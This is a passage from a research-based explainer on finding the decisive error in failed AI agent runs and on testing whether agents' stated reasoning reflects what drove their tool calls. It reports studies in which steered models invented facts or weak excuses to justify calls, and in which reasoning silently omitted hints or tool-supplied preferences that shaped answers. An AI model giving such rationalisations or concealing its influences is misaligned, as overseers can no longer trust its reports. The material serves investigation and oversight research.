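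The final check compares the chosen step with the two steps on either side. The model has to give reasons for and against each one, because a model that has already chosen an answer tends to justify it.

Rafi and colleagues tested FALAT on all of Who&When with three models. Its best exact-step accuracy was 46.0% on the short logs (with MiniMax 2.5) and 29.1% on the long ones (with DeepSeek V3.2). Pooling the MiniMax results over both groups gives about 40%, well below DeFA's 48.9% to 52.7%. But DeFA used newer models, so the difference may not come from the method.

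Removing the written expectation lowered accuracy on short logs from 42.0% to 36.5% with GPT-5.4-Mini. On long logs, removing it made no real difference (22.2% with it and 22.4% without).

### AgenTracer: training a small model for the job

DeFA and FALAT give a general-purpose model a procedure to follow. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, instead trained a small model specifically to find the decisive step. Training needs many labelled failures, and they produced more than 2,000 automatically in two ways:

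- **Repairing failed runs.** A model that has the correct answer goes through the run from the start and proposes a small correction at each step. The system re-runs the task after each correction, and labels the first step where this leads to success.
- **Breaking successful runs.** The system corrupts a randomly chosen step and re-runs the rest. If the run now fails, the corrupted step becomes the label.

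They then trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, with reinforcement learning. The model proposes several answers for each run and receives a higher reward for those that match the labelled agent and step.

The training had a large effect. According to scores that Rafi and colleagues collected, Qwen3-8B found the exact step in 5.6% of the short Who&When logs and 3.5% of the long ones before the training, while AgenTracer-8B found it in 37.3% and 20.7%. Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model of the time, did about as well, with 38.8% and 18.9%. A company could run an 8B model on its own hardware and keep its customers' data in-house.

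Some labels from repaired runs probably mark an early step where the retry succeeded by chance, because the procedure accepts the first correction that works and has no placebo runs.

### Why scores are higher on Who&When Pro

The 2025 collection is small, and its labels depend on human judgement. Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Who&When Pro*, avoided both problems by causing the failures themselves. They produced 12,326 failed runs from 26 benchmarks, some of them with images or video. The procedure has four stages:

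1. Take a run that succeeded and choose a step.
2. Replay everything before that step exactly as it happened.
3. Add an instruction to the agent's prompt that makes it commit an error at the chosen step.
4. Let the agent continue normally from there.

As Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *ReCast*, the collection includes only runs in which the injected error turned success into failure. The label is then the step with the error, and nobody has to judge where the run went wrong. (It may not be perfect. Judging by Luan and colleagues' repeated runs, a few of these might have failed without the injected error.)

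Models do far better on Deng and colleagues' 300 runs from the new collection than on Who&When. Given the whole log and a plain prompt, GLM-5.2 found the exact step 69.7% of the time on the new runs and 17.9% on Who&When. With Qwen3.8-Max, two of the plain prompts tied for second place behind DeFA. Cleaner labels may explain part of the difference, since a model can't match a label that is wrong or arbitrary, but there are at least three other explanations.

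**Who&When Pro's runs are shorter than TraceElephant's.** Duan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RecordRoute*, count 38,140 candidate records in Who&When Pro's 6,257 text runs, or about six per run. TraceElephant, whose failures occurred naturally, has 27 steps per run. In the *RecordRoute* tests, choosing a step at random was right 31.1% of the time on Who&When Pro, averaged over the agent systems, and 8.7% of the time on TraceElephant.

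**The error is often at the end.** Always blaming the last step would be right in 49.4% of the Who&When Pro text runs, but in only 2.3% of the TraceElephant runs. Deng and colleagues chose their 300 runs to cover a range of lengths and error positions, so the error's position should affect scores on those runs less.

**An injected error may be recognisable by itself.** Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, tested this with a simple classifier that scores each step by its words. It found the faulty step in all 311 runs of ALFAgent, which plays text games, and in 95.2% of 3,276 runs of the smolagents system. It did this even though it reads each step alone and so can't notice, for example, that an order number differs from the one in an earlier list. GPT-4.1, reading the complete logs, found the faulty step in 58.8% of the ALFAgent runs.

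Some of these mistakes may be easy to recognise from the text of the step. Xu and Gao could not tell whether the classifier detected a plainly stated mistake or a trace of the injected instruction. In ALFAgent, the agent's written reasoning also stops after the faulty step, so a rule that picks the last step with any reasoning is right 99.7% of the time, regardless of what the reasoning says.

A tool trained on such data can learn to rely on this clue. Xu and Gao trained small models on the ALFAgent labels, and the models scored at least 99.7%. When Xu and Gao added ordinary reasoning to the steps after the error, those scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points. The scores of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no such training, fell by at most nine points.

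It is less clear that injected errors are easier for a general model that reads the whole run. Xu and Gao also examined AFTraj, a collection with both kinds of failure:

| Method | Correct on 108 injected failures | Correct on 55 natural failures |
|---|---|---|
| Word classifier, one step at a time | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63.9% | 54.5% |

The word classifier did much worse on natural failures than on injected ones, while GPT-4.1 did slightly better. The comparison is rough because there are few natural failures and all the coding failures are injected.

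RecordRoute itself shows how far a score can fall outside Who&When Pro. It ranks steps by their words and fragments of words, and learns from labelled runs. It found the exact step in 90.9% of the Who&When Pro text runs but only 27.1% of the TraceElephant runs, although Duan and colleagues trained it separately for each collection. TraceElephant's runs are longer, and with 218 of them there is also much less to learn from. When the researchers tested RecordRoute on Who&When Pro systems missing from its training data, it was right in 49.0% of runs, no better than always blaming the last step. (It did beat that rule when each system counted equally.)

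A company choosing a diagnostic tool should therefore give little weight to a score of 80% or 90% on injected errors. The results on natural failures are a better guide, and testing the tool on a few dozen labelled failures from the company's own agents would be better still.

### What a model's internal activity reveals

A model may process information that its answer leaves out. Zheng and colleagues tested whether the decisive step can be detected in a model's activations even when the model names the wrong step. Activations are the model's internal numbers, which OAT and SOAP also use.

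They used a linear probe, which is about the simplest classifier there is. For every step, it takes the activations `x` at the step's last token, multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds the results:

`score = w · x + b`

The step with the highest score is the probe's answer. The researchers learned the weights from labelled runs and left the language model itself unchanged. They did this for seven small open models with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. The ranges below run from the lowest-scoring model to the highest, using each model's best result from three kinds of prompt:

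| Method | Exact step, short logs | Exact step, long logs |
|---|---|---|
| Best prompt | 11.1–23.8% | 3.6–17.9% |
| Linear probe | 36.5–47.6% | 17.9–28.6% |
| Grafting | 22.2–38.1% | 10.7–28.6% |

The probe did better than the prompts for every model. On short logs, it raised the score of the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen from 14.3% to 47.6%, close to the 50.8% that Claude Opus 5 achieved with a prompt in the same study.

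Grafting, in the last row, is meant to get the information into the model's own answer. The researchers identify the parts of the model that attend most to the decisive step and the parts that most influence the answer, then use the first group's choice to adjust the second. This usually helped less than the probe, but it beat the best prompt for every model.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models contain more information about the failing step than appears in their answers. That may be right, but the comparison favours the probe, because it was trained on labelled Who&When runs and the prompted models were not. RecordRoute was also trained on labels, and it found the exact step in 37.5% of the 126 short Who&When logs using only their text. The test splits differ, but this result suggests that much of the probe's advantage could come from learning what labelled steps tend to look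 like.

Jin and colleagues' measurements are another reason for some caution. In activations from a model's last layer, they found that the decisive step looked much like the other steps in the same run. This is compatible with Zheng and colleagues' result, since they tried every layer and trained a classifier to find the difference. Jin and colleagues then trained their own system, ReCast, on activations from selected layers. It beat the strongest competing method by 5.7 and 9.2 percentage points on the two parts of Who&When.

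Zheng and colleagues didn't probe a large model, and the gap may be smaller in models that already answer well. A company that uses a model through a provider's API normally can't read its activations. It could still use a small open model to read the logs of an agent that runs on a larger one, as OAT and SOAP do.

### Using the answer as a shortlist

Because a tool's first choice of step is so often wrong, it makes more sense to ask for several candidates. On the 126 short Who&When logs, RecordRoute's first choice was correct 37.5% of the time, but the labelled step was among its top three in 77.8% of runs. The logs are so short that a random ranking would put the labelled step in the top three 34.6% of the time. Even a basic keyword search that ranked steps by their similarity to the task had the labelled step in its top three in 65.9% of runs, although its first choice was correct in only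 12.7%.

Investigators need to search more widely in long logs, where FALAT's answer was within five steps of the labelled step in 43% to 53% of runs, depending on the model. Someone who reads the answer and five steps either side of it, 11 steps in all, will miss the labelled step about half the time. It also helps to trace the wrong values back from the damage, and to read any step that both FALAT and the trace point to.

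A second model can add candidates for the decisive step, because both answers belong on the list when two models disagree. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) had four leading models mark the first mistake in failed coding runs. Models from different families agreed on the exact step in only 21 of 57 cases.

The question put to the model also matters. Shen and colleagues found that the newest models reported mistakes in 8 of 10 and 10 of 10 successful runs. Even if those mistakes were real, they didn't cause a failure, because the runs succeeded. A prompt should therefore describe the damage and ask which steps led to it. For the refund, that means telling the model that the ledger shows 400 euros against order 5102 and that the customer wanted a refund for order 5120.

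The investigator then checks each candidate against the log, starting with whether any text the tool quotes appears at that step. The remaining checks are the same as for a suspect found by tracing back from the damage. If the tool listed steps 3, 4 and 5 of the refund run, the investigator would rule out the policy check at step 4, because it only used the number already in the note, and keep step 5 because of the missing confirmation. That would leave steps 3 and 5 to test by replay.

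The type of error that a tool reports needs to be checked separately from the step. Wang, Ge and colleagues found that models reading the logs of coding agents identified the type of failure far more reliably than the step. On Who&When Pro the reverse was true. DeFA with GLM-5.2 named the right step in 80.3% of runs but the right type of error in only 41.0%. Which is easier to identify probably depends on how finely the categories divide the errors. RecordRoute named the type correctly in 78.9% of the Who&When Pro text runs when it used the text of the step it had selected, and in 71.0% when it used the whole log, where the error is mixed up with its consequences. An investigator can likewise choose the step first and then classify the error in it.

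## Evidence that an agent can choose a tool before it reasons

The model's own text often includes a reason for the decisive step. Suppose the refund agent wrote this just before the payment at step 5: "The policy check says the order is eligible, so I will issue the refund." The model may already have chosen to issue the refund before it wrote that sentence, even though the sentence reads like the cause of the payment. Giving reasons that fit a choice but did not produce it is called post-hoc rationalisation, and the classic evidence for it comes from people.

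### The stockings experiment

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by in a shop which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best, and why. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered.

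In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", which made them more likely to answer "Tide" when they later had to name a detergent. On average, word pairs like this raised the frequency of the expected answer from 10% to 20%. The students could remember the pairs but hardly ever gave them as a reason. They said instead that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it.

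According to Nisbett and Wilson, people asked to explain a choice look for a plausible cause rather than remembering the actual one. People who had only read a description of an experiment made predictions much like the participants' explanations. Such an explanation can still be correct if the actual cause is also plausible.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that some people in the stockings experiment may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophy article, argues that those who take the experiment as proof that introspection is untrustworthy have misidentified what introspection is about.

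A language model may explain itself wrongly for quite different reasons than the shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's study did. But researchers can measure a model's internal activity before it explains itself and then change that activity, which Nisbett and Wilson could not do with people.

### Probes and steering

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, used both techniques to study when a model decides to call a tool. The first is the linear probe, the simple classifier that Zheng and colleagues used to locate failures. Here the probe reads the activations `x` at one point in the text, and a standard formula turns its weighted sum, `w · x`, into a probability that the model will call a tool:

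`probability of a call = 1 / (1 + e^(−w · x))`

The researchers trained separate probes for nine positions, from just before the reasoning begins to the first word after it ends. They tested each probe on examples not used to train it.

A probe can only show that the activations predict the choice. To test whether they also influence it, the researchers used steering, which adds a fixed set of numbers to the activations while the model runs. They averaged the activations that preceded tool calls, and subtracted the average of those that preceded other responses:

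`v = average before a call − average before no call`

`x′ = x + αv`

A positive α pushes the model towards calling a tool and a negative α pushes it away. The size of α sets the strength of the push.

### What the probe found before any reasoning

The study, published in April, tested two small open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, with 4 and 9 billion parameters. The models had to decide whether to call a tool for requests from two benchmarks, When2Call and the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). The right tool was available for some requests, and no tool fitted the others.

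The results are given as AUROC, which is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen example in which the model went on to call a tool than to one in which it didn't. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Before either model had written any reasoning, AUROC was above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three.

The probes' scores fell after the reasoning began, reached a low about 5% of the way through, and recovered to nearly 1 by the end. The early and final readings agreed in more than 80% of cases. A larger model, GPT-OSS-20B, also had a strong early signal and the same dip, but its early and final readings agreed less often.

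### Steering the choice

The researchers then steered the models on examples they had kept out of the earlier analysis, 100 for each direction in each setting. This table shows how often the strongest push changed the model's choice:

| Model and benchmark | Pushed towards a call | Pushed away from a call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 62% | 49% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 53% | 26% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 21% | 11% |
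| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 79% | 58% |

(Another of the paper's tables implies 45% rather than 49% for the first row.)

As a control, Esakkiraja and colleagues steered with a direction of similar strength from an unrelated task about true and false statements. This changed none of the choices, so the flips were not simply the result of disturbing the model. Still, in half of the eight tests, most choices stayed the same even under the strongest steering towards the opposite action. For GLM-Z1-9B on When2Call, tripling the strength of steering away from a call made almost no difference.

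### Reasons for a choice the researchers imposed

Steering is useful for studying rationalisation because researchers know what changed the model's choice and can check how its reasoning accounts for the change.

In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to "play baby Shark", and the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, the model reasoned that it had no way to play a song and told the user so. When steered towards a tool call, it noted that the request was about music rather than volume, but argued that setting the volume to 100 was the right action because `set_volume` was the available function. It then called `set_volume(100)`.

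Steering the model away from a call could produce doubts that sounded equally reasonable. A user wanted a unisex salon in Pleasanton, and the model had a suitable search tool. Without steering, it called the tool after five sentences. When steered away from the call, it wrote that the tool's description gave "New York, NY" as an example city, questioned whether it needed the state as well, and asked the user for more details.

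Two language models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared each steered response with the original and put it into one of six categories. The table pools both models and both benchmarks, and includes only the 602 responses that the judges put into the same category:

| How the steered response differed | Switched to a call (161) | Switched to no call (88) | Same choice (353) |
|---|---|---|---|
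| Invented facts, values or user intentions to support its action | 67% | 5% | 1% |
| Acknowledged an obstacle, then dismissed it on weak grounds | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Argued fluently for a different action, with no visible conflict | 1% | 26% | 1% |
| Hedged and re-evaluated much more | 0% | 33% | 29% |
| Wavered between actions | 2% | 36% | 1% |
| No meaningful difference | 0% | 0% | 68% |

When steering produced a call, the models almost always defended it in their reasoning with an invention or a weak excuse. They mostly hedged or wavered when steering prevented a call, which gives a reader some warning. The evidence for rationalisation therefore comes mainly from the first column. In all eight tests, the reasoning was also longer on average when steering flipped the decision than it had been before steering, by between 5% and about 100%, so long reasoning doesn't show that a model weighed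 the choice more carefully.

The two judges agreed on 62% to 93% of the responses, depending on the setting, compared with the one in six expected if they had picked categories at random. However, the researchers told them which response was steered, which may have made them more likely to find fault with it. Some of their disagreements matter little here because they were about whether a response invented support for the call or dismissed an obstacle to it, and both are ways of defending the call.

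### A default tendency to call

*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, October 2026) traces the early tendency to call a tool partly to the prompt that the harness puts around the user's request. The study used pairs of programming requests that differed in one verb. The main model, Qwen3-8B, called a tool when asked to "write" a function but answered in text when asked to "discuss" it.

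The prompt around the request had three parts: the model's role, the descriptions of the tools, and instructions on how to format a call. The researchers removed parts of it and measured the average probability of a call for neutral requests and for requests that asked for analysis:

| Prompt around the request | Neutral request | Request for analysis |
|---|---|---|
| All three parts | 85% | 0.4% |
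| No tool descriptions | 95% | 41% |
| Formatting instructions only | 100% | 99.5% |
| No formatting instructions | about 0% | about 0% |

With the formatting instructions in the prompt, the model tended to call a tool whenever it had a task to do. Analysis verbs such as "discuss" suppressed this tendency, while verbs such as "write" had little effect on it. Gong and colleagues also broke down the activity of four of the network's layers into more than 650,000 components. Some of these were more active for analysis verbs and made a tool call less likely. When the researchers switched off the five with the strongest such effect, the model began calling tools in 25.5% of the analysis requests.

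They also computed a steering direction from 300 of the pairs. On separate pairs, adding it to the activations produced a call for every analysis request, and subtracting it prevented every call for the "write" type. These scores are perfect partly because the researchers kept only pairs in which the verb changed the model's choice. A harder test used long customer-service conversations from τ²-bench, a later version of τ-bench, with at least 16 tools available. There, subtracting the same direction prevented 36.7% of the calls the model would have made, and adding it produced calls in 70.0% of the turns where the model would have answered in text. A random direction of the same strength changed 1.5% and 0% of these choices, respectively.

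The same pattern of suppression appeared in all seven models tested, which came from the Qwen, Mistral and Granite families and had 4 to 24 billion parameters. Steering worked less well in Granite-3.3-8B. For requests that implied an action without naming one, subtracting the direction prevented 35.5% of calls in that model, compared with 93.1% in Qwen3-8B.

Gong and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B with its reasoning switched off, so the tool call was the first thing it wrote. Their study shows that a model can choose to call a tool without any written reasoning, but it can't show whether reasoning would have changed the choice. It also suggests that if the refund agent paid when it should have asked a question, the harness's formatting instructions may have contributed. An investigator could easily miss this cause, because the agent's stated reasoning is unlikely to mention those instructions.

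### Why a readable signal may not be a decision

A probe may predict an action because the prompt makes the action easy to guess. If a user wants to hear a song and the only tool controls the volume, anyone who reads the prompt can guess that a sensible model won't call it. Comparing the probe with a classifier that sees only the text would show how much the activations add. Esakkiraja and colleagues report no such comparison, so easy requests may account for some of their probe's high AUROC.

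*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) did compare a probe's predictions with predictions from the text alone. Its model, Qwen3-8B, followed a group conversation and had to decide whether to speak or stay silent. Before the model reasoned, the probe predicted its choice with an AUROC of 0.664, hardly better than the 0.631 from the text alone. After the reasoning, the probe's AUROC was 0.976. For a version trained to decide without reasoning, the probe reached 0.997 at the same early point, against 0.621 from the text. So an early decision does leave a clear signal, and the probe found no such signal in the reasoning version before it reasoned.

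A probe trained to predict tool calls may also be partly detecting whether the request needs a tool, since models usually call tools when they need them. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) trained probes to predict that need, and reached an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96 in six models. The information was present even when a model failed to act on it. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) trained a separate probe for the action itself. That probe could predict the action, and steering could reverse the action, so the signal is less likely to be only about need.

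Another possibility is that the probe detects the word the model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this on puzzles with several possible answers. Just before Qwen3.5-4B first mentioned a wrong candidate, one probe could identify that candidate 96.6% of the time, but a second probe identified the model's eventual answer only 22.1% of the time, close to chance. The problem is not universal, since when Qwen3-8B reasoned about exam questions, its final answer was easier to read than the next candidate. It also matters less for a probe placed before the reasoning starts, where the next word is not a tool call, but it could inflate the nearly perfect scores at the end of the reasoning.

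### What steering can and cannot show

Steering is an artificial intervention, and a model that defends an imposed choice may not defend a choice it made itself. Esakkiraja and colleagues also computed their steering direction from activations before the reasoning, but applied it while the model read the prompt and throughout its response. The steering could therefore have affected the reasoning, or the final choice directly, without changing any early decision.

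One of their results suggests that the reasoning affected the choice. The strongest push changed between 18% and 29% of Qwen3-4B's choices with reasoning off, and between 26% and 62% with it on. If the reasoning had no effect, it is hard to see why switching it on should make the choice easier to change. Perhaps the push first altered what the model wrote, and the text then led it to a different action.

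*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) discusses the same ambiguity in its experiments, in which five small models answered yes-or-no questions. Some of the steered models invented premises, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Others stated correct premises and then gave an answer that didn't follow from them, which is harder to explain if the written reasoning produced the answer. But the steering also acted on the answer itself, so it may have biased the answer directly. Random directions also flipped a fair number of answers, and steering had little success with the one reasoning model tested.

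### Choices that form during reasoning

Even a real early preference can change. In Esakkiraja and colleagues' study, the early and late readings agreed more than 80% of the time, so up to a fifth of the choices may have changed along the way.

In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked how an agent's preferred move changed during its reasoning as it moved through a simple maze with a locked door. They interrupted its reasoning at many points across 1,276 decisions and made it choose one of four directions. The agent gave its eventual move an average probability of 0.35 in the first tenth of its reasoning, not far above the 0.25 expected by chance, and 0.92 in the final quarter. Its preferred move changed six times on average before it settled.

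The agent typically settled on a tool about halfway through its reasoning. When its text clearly announced a choice, the announcement came a median of 523 tokens after the preference had stopped changing. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found a similar pattern in several families of reasoning models. The models often moved from short-lived guesses to a stable answer in a single step, and the remaining steps didn't change the probability of that answer.

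How early a model settles on an answer seems to depend on how difficult the question is. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters and GPT-OSS with 120 billion. On general-knowledge questions, probes could often predict the model's answer from the start, long before the text revealed it. On graduate-level science questions, the probes began near chance and improved as the reasoning went on. DeepSeek-R1's text also contained about twice as many moments of backtracking, reconsideration or sudden realisation per step when the model was not highly confident from the beginning as when it was. Those moments are some evidence that the model had not yet settled on an answer.

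Larger versions of DeepSeek-R1 tended to settle on an answer earlier than smaller ones when given the same general-knowledge questions. Results from small models may therefore understate how often large models choose an answer before reasoning, at least on questions that are easy for them. But Boppana and colleagues studied multiple-choice answers, and nobody has shown that tool calls in the strongest current models follow the same pattern.

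### The reason beside a bad call

In the refund run, this evidence applies most directly to step 5, where the agent could either pay or ask the customer to confirm the item. That was a choice about whether to call a tool, and probably an easy one that a capable model may make early. The evidence applies much less to step 3, where the mistake was in an argument (5102 instead of 5120), because neither of the two main studies tested whether a model chooses a call's arguments before it reasons.

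A fluent reason beside a bad call may be what produced the call or a rationalisation of it, and the reason alone doesn't show which. An incident report can safely state that the agent wrote that the order was eligible and then paid 400 euros, but not that it paid for that reason. If the shop assumed it did, it might rewrite the policy tool's message and find that the agent still paid without asking and gave a new reason. To find out whether the reason mattered, someone has to change it and check whether the call changes too.

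## Testing whether a stated reason influenced the action

Faithfulness is the degree to which stated reasoning reflects what drove an action. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes it in terms of the route information takes. In faithful reasoning, the prompt shapes the reasoning, which then shapes the answer. Reasoning is unfaithful when something in the prompt can also change the answer without passing through the written reasoning.

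Before the payment, the refund agent said that the policy check had found the order eligible. This remark may have had no effect on the payment, or it may have had an effect but left out something else that mattered, such as the harness's instructions on how to format a call.

Probes and steering can examine such questions, but they require access to the model's internals, which few investigators have. The tests in this table need only the model's text and actions, except that the second and third also require control over the text the model continues from.

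| Test | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Plant an influence and check whether the reasoning admits it | The reasoning leaves out something that mattered |
| Edit or remove the reasoning and see whether the action changes | The action does not depend on the reasoning |
| Keep the reasoning and sample the next call many times | The reasoning does not settle the details of the call |
| Compare the decision with the agent's own stated inputs and rule | The decision does not follow from the reasons given |

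### Planting an influence

Researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint very probably caused the switch, and honest reasoning should mention it:

`admission rate = switched answers whose reasoning admits the hint / all switched answers`

*CRoS* (2026) uses only hints that suggest a wrong answer, and only questions the model gets right without a hint, so a switch to the hinted answer is unlikely to be the model's own mistake. It also uses open-ended questions, because a model could pick the hinted option by luck in a multiple-choice test.

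The idea goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin and colleagues, 2023). According to *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, that study built sets of similar cases that differed in a biasing feature. The feature changed the models' answers, but their reasoning never mentioned it. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) applied the test to models trained to reason at length before answering. According to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), the Anthropic study used six kinds of hint, and the rate at which models acknowledged using one was often below 20%.

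Information that influences an agent often comes from tool results rather than the user's message. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether the source matters. They gave 15 open models, with 4 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters, questions on which people disagree, such as a county board's vote on resettling refugees. Each prompt also contained evidence of the user's views, worded identically whether it appeared in the message or in a tool result. Some of this evidence stated the preference outright, and some was raw material, such as emails, that the model had to infer it from.

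Gema and colleagues required the reasoning to record a decision to tailor the answer to the preference, not just mention the preference. All 15 models recorded such a decision less often when the evidence came from a tool, with gaps ranging from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. All of them also did so less often when they had to infer the preference.

A low admission rate matters little if the model rarely follows the preference, so the study also measured how often an answer followed it silently:

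`silent adoption = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − admission rate)`

If half of the answers follow the preference and the reasoning mentions this in 70% of those cases, silent adoption is 0.5 × 0.3, or 15%. Silent adoption was higher for evidence from tools in every model, by 3 to 21 percentage points.

Some of these cases may be coincidences, because each preference is one of only two sides and a model can take that side for other reasons. The researchers reduced this problem by excluding cases where the model took a firm position without the evidence. But if tool results had less influence on the models, more of the remaining matches would be coincidental, which could explain part of the gap.

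Telling models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source didn't reliably fix the problem. The gap between how open they were about evidence from messages and from tools narrowed in seven models and widened in four. In four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the models became less open about evidence in the user's message. So a company can't assume that adding "always explain your sources" to an agent's instructions will make the agent's reasoning more complete.

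Models also give unfaithful reasons without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites research in which leading models could answer "yes" to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?" The reasoning behind at least one of those answers must contain an error.

An omission does not make the stated reasons false. Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests count incomplete reasoning as unfaithful, although a short text cannot describe everything a neural network computes. In some models, more than half of the reasoning that failed the hint test was faithful according to other tests. The agent's sentence about eligibility could therefore have influenced the refund payment while revealing little about other influences.

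### Editing or removing the reasoning

If a reason influenced an action, changing the reason should sometimes change the action. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it, paraphrased it or replaced it with filler, then checked whether the answers changed. Models varied widely in how much their answers depended on their reasoning. According to *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, a model with 13 billion parameters depended on its reasoning more than both smaller and larger models in the same family.

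If a large model can answer an easy question without reasoning, deleting its reasoning won't change the answer, and this alone isn't a sign of deception. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* reviews research that supports this reading, in which answers depended more on the reasoning when problems needed more computation and when models had been trained to reason.

Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, published in October, applied such tests to agents. The agents had to move unlocked files into an archive and leave locked ones alone. From time to time, a message announced that a file's lock had changed but not whether the file was now locked, so an agent had to work this out from the history. The whole history stayed in its context. This table shows how often an attempt to move or delete a file broke the rule:

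| Model | With reasoning before each command | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.4–2.3% | 22.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 3.4–4.8% | 15.2% |

The reasoning helped because of its content. A row of dots of the same length did not reproduce the benefit, and neither did reasoning the model had written for another episode. In the most direct test, the agent received reasoning written for a history that differed in the state of one lock. The agent acted on that reasoning even though its own history contradicted it. Okcu and colleagues found something similar in their maze. When they moved part of the reasoning from one decision to another and made the model choose a direction, its choice followed the transplanted text.

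Mouseli and Moayedi also studied a situation like step 3 of the refund run, where the agent relied on its own note. They took cases where an agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, then announced a change that locked it. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 31 of 75 cases when it could read its old notes, and in 10 of 75 when it couldn't. With fresh reasoning and the notes, it still moved the file in 21 cases. In all 21, the reasoning concluded that the file was unlocked, so a reader of the log would have found the mistake just before the bad command.

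A stated reason can also have little influence on the action. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) tested DeepThinkVLA, a model that writes reasoning and then controls a robot arm. Reversing the part of the reasoning that specified whether the gripper should close on the target changed the arm's approach by only 0.1 millimetres. The gripper command changed in 18.8% of the edited segments, but replacing the reasoning with gibberish changed it more often. The robot's action therefore depended a little on the presence of normal text, but hardly at all on what the text meant.

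That comparison with gibberish is worth copying, because any strange text may disturb a model. *Project Ariadne* (2026) replaces one of an agent's thoughts with a contradictory one, then has the agent generate all its later thoughts again. If the final answer stays the same, the agent may have ignored the edited thought, or it may have noticed the contradiction and corrected it. Reading the new thoughts helps distinguish the two.

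### Sampling the call again from the same reasoning

Even reasoning that influences a tool call may leave much of the call open. *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning* (Kang, Diao and colleagues, May 2026) measured how much. Its agents answered questions about images and could run Python code, search the web or zoom in on part of a picture. The researchers took the reasoning before the first tool call in failed runs, held it fixed and had the model continue from it 16 times. A language model then grouped the resulting calls by purpose, so that differences in wording alone didn't count.

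The 16 calls fell into about three groups on average (2.9 to 3.4, depending on the tool), and in roughly 30% of cases all 16 fell into one group. The same reasoning usually led to calls with different purposes, and the logged call was only one of them.

Kang and colleagues used this to train agents. When every attempt with a tool had failed, their method kept the reasoning and sampled new calls, because the reasoning may have been sound and only the call wrong. An investigator can use the same distinction to narrow down where an error began. Suppose the refund agent wrote before step 3 that it needed to refund the lamp, and the shop samples the note 20 times from that point. If 18 of the notes contain 5120, the reasoning was probably adequate and the agent slipped when it wrote the number. If the reasoning already says "order 5102" and all 20 notes repeat it, the error began in the reasoning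 or earlier.

The number of groups does not measure faithfulness directly. Twenty identical calls may mean that the reasoning determined the call, or that the user's request left only one sensible call. To find out which, the shop would also have to sample calls with the reasoning removed. If those match the first twenty, the reasoning made no visible difference.

### Whether the decision follows from the agent's own rule

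In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (June 2026), Wang separates two steps that people often treat as one. An agent goes from its reasoning to a stated decision, then from that decision to an action. Wang studied both steps in simulated Texas Hold'em poker, where a program can calculate a reference action for every decision, and ran 200 hands with each of three models.

To test the second step, he had agents end their reasoning with a line naming their decision, followed by the command for the game. He compared the stated decision with the command, and also tried a cruder method that searched the reasoning for phrases such as "should raise".

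| Model | Action contradicts the decision, by phrase search | Action contradicts the decision, by explicit line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | Too little text to measure | 1.4% |

The phrase search made the agents look far less consistent than they were. An agent that considers calling before it decides to raise mentions both actions, and the search took the last match, which was often the wrong one. The search also found no decision in about half of Haiku's responses. A company that wants to detect mismatches automatically should therefore have its agents state each decision in a fixed format.

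The low rates are weaker evidence of faithfulness than they may appear. The decision line comes just before the command, so the two would also match if the model had chosen the action before it began to reason.

To test the step from reasoning to decision, Wang had agents write down four things:

- **Equity**, the agent's estimate of its chance of winning the pot.
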